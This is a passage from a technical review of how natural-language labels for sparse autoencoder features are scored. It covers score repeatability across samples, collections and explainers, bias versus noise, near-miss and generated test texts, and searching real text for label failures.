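The collection also determines which features anyone can test. Paulo and colleagues recorded the activations of a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features, on 10 million tokens of web text. About 15 percent of the features never activated, and 30 percent activated 200 times or fewer. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 1 and 15 percent. A test on an unfamiliar collection therefore leaves out many of the features specific to the familiar one.

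### How repeatable are the scores?

The example of the four labels comes from a larger experiment by van der Ben and colleagues on whether a feature's score stays the same when a tester changes something that ought not to matter. They used SAEs for two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from each collection. They changed the collection, the sample of texts, the explainer or the wording of the label, and measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient,

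$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores when the conditions change. A value of 1 means no feature's score changes with the conditions. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when one feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features. In the table, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

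| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of texts (5) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection (4) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label (4) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues drew a random sample of 10 texts from each feature's 100 highest-activating texts, and did this five times with a new label each time. The labels changed little. One Pythia feature received five nearly identical labels about algebraic equations, with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. They conclude that the noise comes from the test texts, not the labels.

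Some of this instability may be peculiar to their set-up. The average simulation score over all the Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and ranking the five draws by average score gives the same order for Apertus. Independent samples for more than 150 features should give nearly equal averages, so something common to each draw must have shifted all the scores together. The software may have picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100. Subtracting each draw's average would remove this effect, but by a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, the coefficients would still be very poor, at about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

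The number of predictions behind each score may also matter. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a prediction for every token, but with the simulation prompt they print, the simulator would give only one number per text. If each score came from only 10 or 20 predictions, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.2 would have a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3, about as large as the differences between features within a draw. The low coefficients would then reflect the small number of predictions more than simulation scoring as Bills and colleagues designed it.

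The test texts may not all have been held out, either. Van der Ben and colleagues call them held-out sequences, but they list a feature's 10 highest-activating texts both as the explainer's evidence and as the positive examples for detection. In the Pile sample, only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features had 10 or more activating texts. For the rest, the 100 "highest-activating" texts may have included many that did not activate the feature. This might help explain why simulation scores on Pythia averaged about 0.19 over the five draws, compared with 0.71 when the tester used only the top 10 texts.

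The results for collections are harder to interpret because the label and the texts changed together, and a feature that responds to programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia than on code anyway. However, agreement was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The average scores don't show this disagreement. On Pythia, the average simulation score was between 0.66 and 0.71 on the three collections of ordinary text and 0.57 on code, but the 10 best-scoring features on one collection overlapped with the 10 best on another no more than expected by chance. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that the choice of collection made little difference to typical scores, but the scores of individual features could still have changed a lot.

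Changing the explainer had a moderate effect. Gemini Flash, the only scorer, gave GPT-4o mini's labels slightly higher average simulation scores than its own (0.75 versus 0.74 on Pythia, and 0.71 versus 0.67 on Apertus). Its scores were therefore not strongly biased toward its own labels, unless GPT-4o mini's labels were better by more than these averages suggest.

The high coefficients for paraphrases are evidence against a private code in the exact wording. The average simulation score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 on Pythia and did not fall on Apertus. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so van der Ben and colleagues warn that biases shared by the two roles may have made the scores look too stable. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, the coefficient for Pythia was 0.80 instead of 0.86.

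A simpler possible explanation for fuzzing's low coefficients is that its average scores, about 0.51 to 0.57, were close to the 0.5 that guessing gives. If almost every feature scores near chance, there are few real differences between features for the coefficient to measure.

### Unreliable scores and biased scores

Van der Ben and colleagues say that they tested reliability, not validity. A score is unreliable if it changes when it should not, and biased if it is wrong in the same direction each time. Write the score of feature $i$ on sample $j$ as

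$$\text{score}_{ij}=q_i+b_i+n_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ is how well the label describes the feature on text in general, $b_i$ is what a familiar but wrong concept adds on this kind of test text, and $n_{ij}$ is noise. If the three are independent,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(n)} .$$

A stable bias therefore raises the coefficient. If $q$ and $b$ each have a variance of 0.03 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.86, which is good by the usual standard, even though real quality accounts for only 43 percent of the variance in scores.

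More samples reduce the noise but not the bias. If the coefficient for a single draw is 0.12, averaging about 8 draws would raise it to 0.5. This is worth doing because a tester needs reliable scores to measure any bias in them. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking reliability over several random draws, and requiring a coefficient of at least 0.5, before comparing SAEs by their label scores. They add that passing this check does not guarantee that the scores are valid. The label "dialogue" would pass easily if the tester averaged enough samples from the same collection.

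### Examples from the whole activation range

Most explainers see only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and most tests use texts from the same range. To measure what this misses, Paulo and colleagues wrote labels for more than 500 features from the top texts, from a random sample of all activating texts, or from a sample spread evenly over the activation range. They tested every label on 100 texts that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, with 10 from each tenth of the range.

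Labels based on top texts were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations and had lower average accuracy on both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing on top texts alone would not have shown this.

One of their examples is a real counterpart to "dialogue". The texts that most strongly activated one feature of Gemma 2 9B were about chemical buffers, buffer zones and buffer states. The explainer labeled the feature as the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". A random sample of the activating texts also included "buffet", "rebuffs", the television character Buffy and the footballer Gianluigi Buffon. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff", and most strongly when they are part of "buffer".

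With the random sample, the explainer wrote a broader label that covered separation in space or time, along with colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy". Accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.93 on detection. But the new label still described meanings, even though the examples shared little except their spelling, and it left out buffets and the footballer. The explainer missed the simpler spelling rule even with wider evidence, as one would expect from a model that looks for concepts first.

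Wider samples can also make labels worse. Given the top texts for another feature, the explainer wrote a label about food and leftovers that was 89 percent accurate on both fuzzing and detection. Given a random sample, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, because the weaker activations had obscured the pattern. It therefore seems best to test every label on the whole range of activations, however its examples were chosen. A tester could write one label from each kind of sample and keep the one that does better on that test. These results come from yes-or-no tests, so the effect on simulation scores may differ in size.

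### Near misses

Texts from the whole range of activations provide harder activating examples, but the texts where the feature is inactive may still be too easy. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1 percent of their data, so inactive texts chosen at random are extremely varied. They rarely contain the word on which the feature fires, and texts without that word cannot show whether the feature responds to it everywhere or only in certain contexts.

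For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the score of the over-broad label "the word *stop*" depends heavily on which silent texts are in the test. If one silent text in 1,000 contains "stop", a test with 100 random silent texts has about a 90 percent chance of including none, in which case the label is right on every text. If all 100 silent texts contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, the label is right on every active text and wrong on every silent one, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

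Paulo and colleagues describe a real feature whose label, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The label did well on fuzzing because the incorrect items were easy to rule out. Correct items had parts of links marked, while incorrect ones mostly had something else marked, so the model only had to recognise a link. In simulation, the model had to predict which part of the address activated the feature, and the label didn't specify that. The two scores are on different scales, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

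Paulo and colleagues suggest using the SAE itself to find near misses systematically. Features with similar directions often respond to related texts, so a tester can take texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. They cite 2024 work by Juang and colleagues and by Macgrath, which found that a significant fraction of labels were not precise enough to distinguish such features. Evidently, labels could score well on random texts that don't activate the feature without being that precise.

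Another advantage of this method here is that the resemblance comes from the subject model. If a language model chose the near misses, its own judgments of similarity would shape the test. Any measure of resemblance catches only some mistakes. Non-activating texts on the same topic as the activating ones lower the score of a false label about topic, and non-activating texts with the same words lower the score of a false label about words, but a false label about style might still score well on both. The near misses also have to match the activating texts in length and layout, since any difference could give the scorer a cue unrelated to the label.

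Near misses make a low score harder to interpret. A correct label that requires a fine distinction, such as "stop" after "won't" but not after "will", may score badly because the simulator misapplies it. To check this, the tester could ask people to apply the same label to the same texts.

### Test texts written by a language model

Suitable near misses and contrast texts may be rare in real collections, but a language model could write them. FADE's clarity measure already relies on generated text, as did half of Huang and colleagues' audit.

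The trouble is that the model writes the cases it expects. Asked for 10 passages of dialogue, it will probably put quotation marks in nearly all of them. Asked for 10 passages that aren't dialogue, it may write recipes and weather reports with no quotation marks at all. Suppose that 9 of the 10 dialogues have quotation marks and none of the other passages do. The feature fires on 9 texts, all of them dialogue, and the score is

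$$r=\frac{9\times 10-0\times 1}{\sqrt{9\times 11\times 10\times 10}}\approx 0.90 .$$

The false label now scores higher than the 0.70 it earned on real text, because the model has removed the song titles and court rulings that counted against it. The explainer never saw any of the texts used for scoring, so they are held out in the ordinary sense, but the expectation behind the label determined which texts were in the set.

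Generated texts can still expose some errors, because the activations come from the subject model. Huang and colleagues used such texts in their audit and found that neurons with high-scoring labels often did not activate on sentences that fit those labels. A language model is good at listing members of a familiar category, so its texts help find labels that are too broad. However, they are likely to miss errors involving properties of the text that the model had no reason to vary, such as punctuation.

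A tester who already has the rival explanation can avoid much of this problem, since a current model can easily write conversations without quotation marks when told to. But someone still has to think of the rival. Asking GPT-4 for counterexamples, as Bills and colleagues did, has the same limit, because it yields only the counterexamples GPT-4 can generate.

Mechanical edits can produce test texts without relying on a model to invent them. A program can take texts on which the feature fires and remove punctuation, change capitalization, replace names or shuffle sentences. If removing only the quotation marks from a conversation stops the feature from firing, the label "dialogue" is in doubt. Applying the same list of edits to every feature stops the tester from choosing only edits that suit a favoured label. A person still has to write the list, and the edited texts may be odd enough to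 make the subject model behave unusually, so testers should check the results on real texts.

### Searching real text for the label's failures

Collections of real text contain cases that neither the explainer nor the tester would have thought of. To find them, a tester can run the subject model on a large collection and rank the texts by $a(x)-s(x,e)$, the feature's activation minus the activation predicted from the label. The highest-ranked texts are those where the feature is strongly active but the label predicts little activation. For "dialogue", these would be the song titles and court rulings.

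When exceptions are common, an unranked sample is likely to include one. If 20 percent of the firing texts are not dialogue, 10 of them chosen at random include at least one exception with probability $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$. If only 1 percent are exceptions, the tester would need 299 texts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Ranking is more useful in that case, and it requires the simulator to read only the texts on which the feature fires, which are few for a typical SAE feature.

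The reverse search, for texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature, takes more compute because nearly every text in the collection is a candidate. A small embedding model can shortlist texts that resemble the label. Its reliance on the ordinary meaning of "dialogue" is not a drawback here, because the aim is to find texts that readers would expect to activate the feature.

High-scoring labels covered only half the strings that Huang and colleagues' audit found, which gives some idea of how many failures a search can find. That count included weak activations, so a search limited to strong ones would probably find fewer.

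Feedback from real activations can also improve the label. After writing its first labels, *NeuronScope* scores each one on held-out text, gives the model the history of labels and scores, and prompts it to write a better one. It draws its texts from a collection of chatbot conversations and a collection of web pages. Across four layers in each of three subject models, these revisions raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, and most of the gain came within five rounds.

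Texts used to guide the revisions are no longer held out, even if the explainer never reads them, because their scores determine which wording is kept. After five rounds, a label may be fitted to those particular texts and to the simulator's tendencies. A fair final score requires texts that were not used to write or revise the label. Taking them from a different collection would also test whether the revised label works on other kinds of writing.
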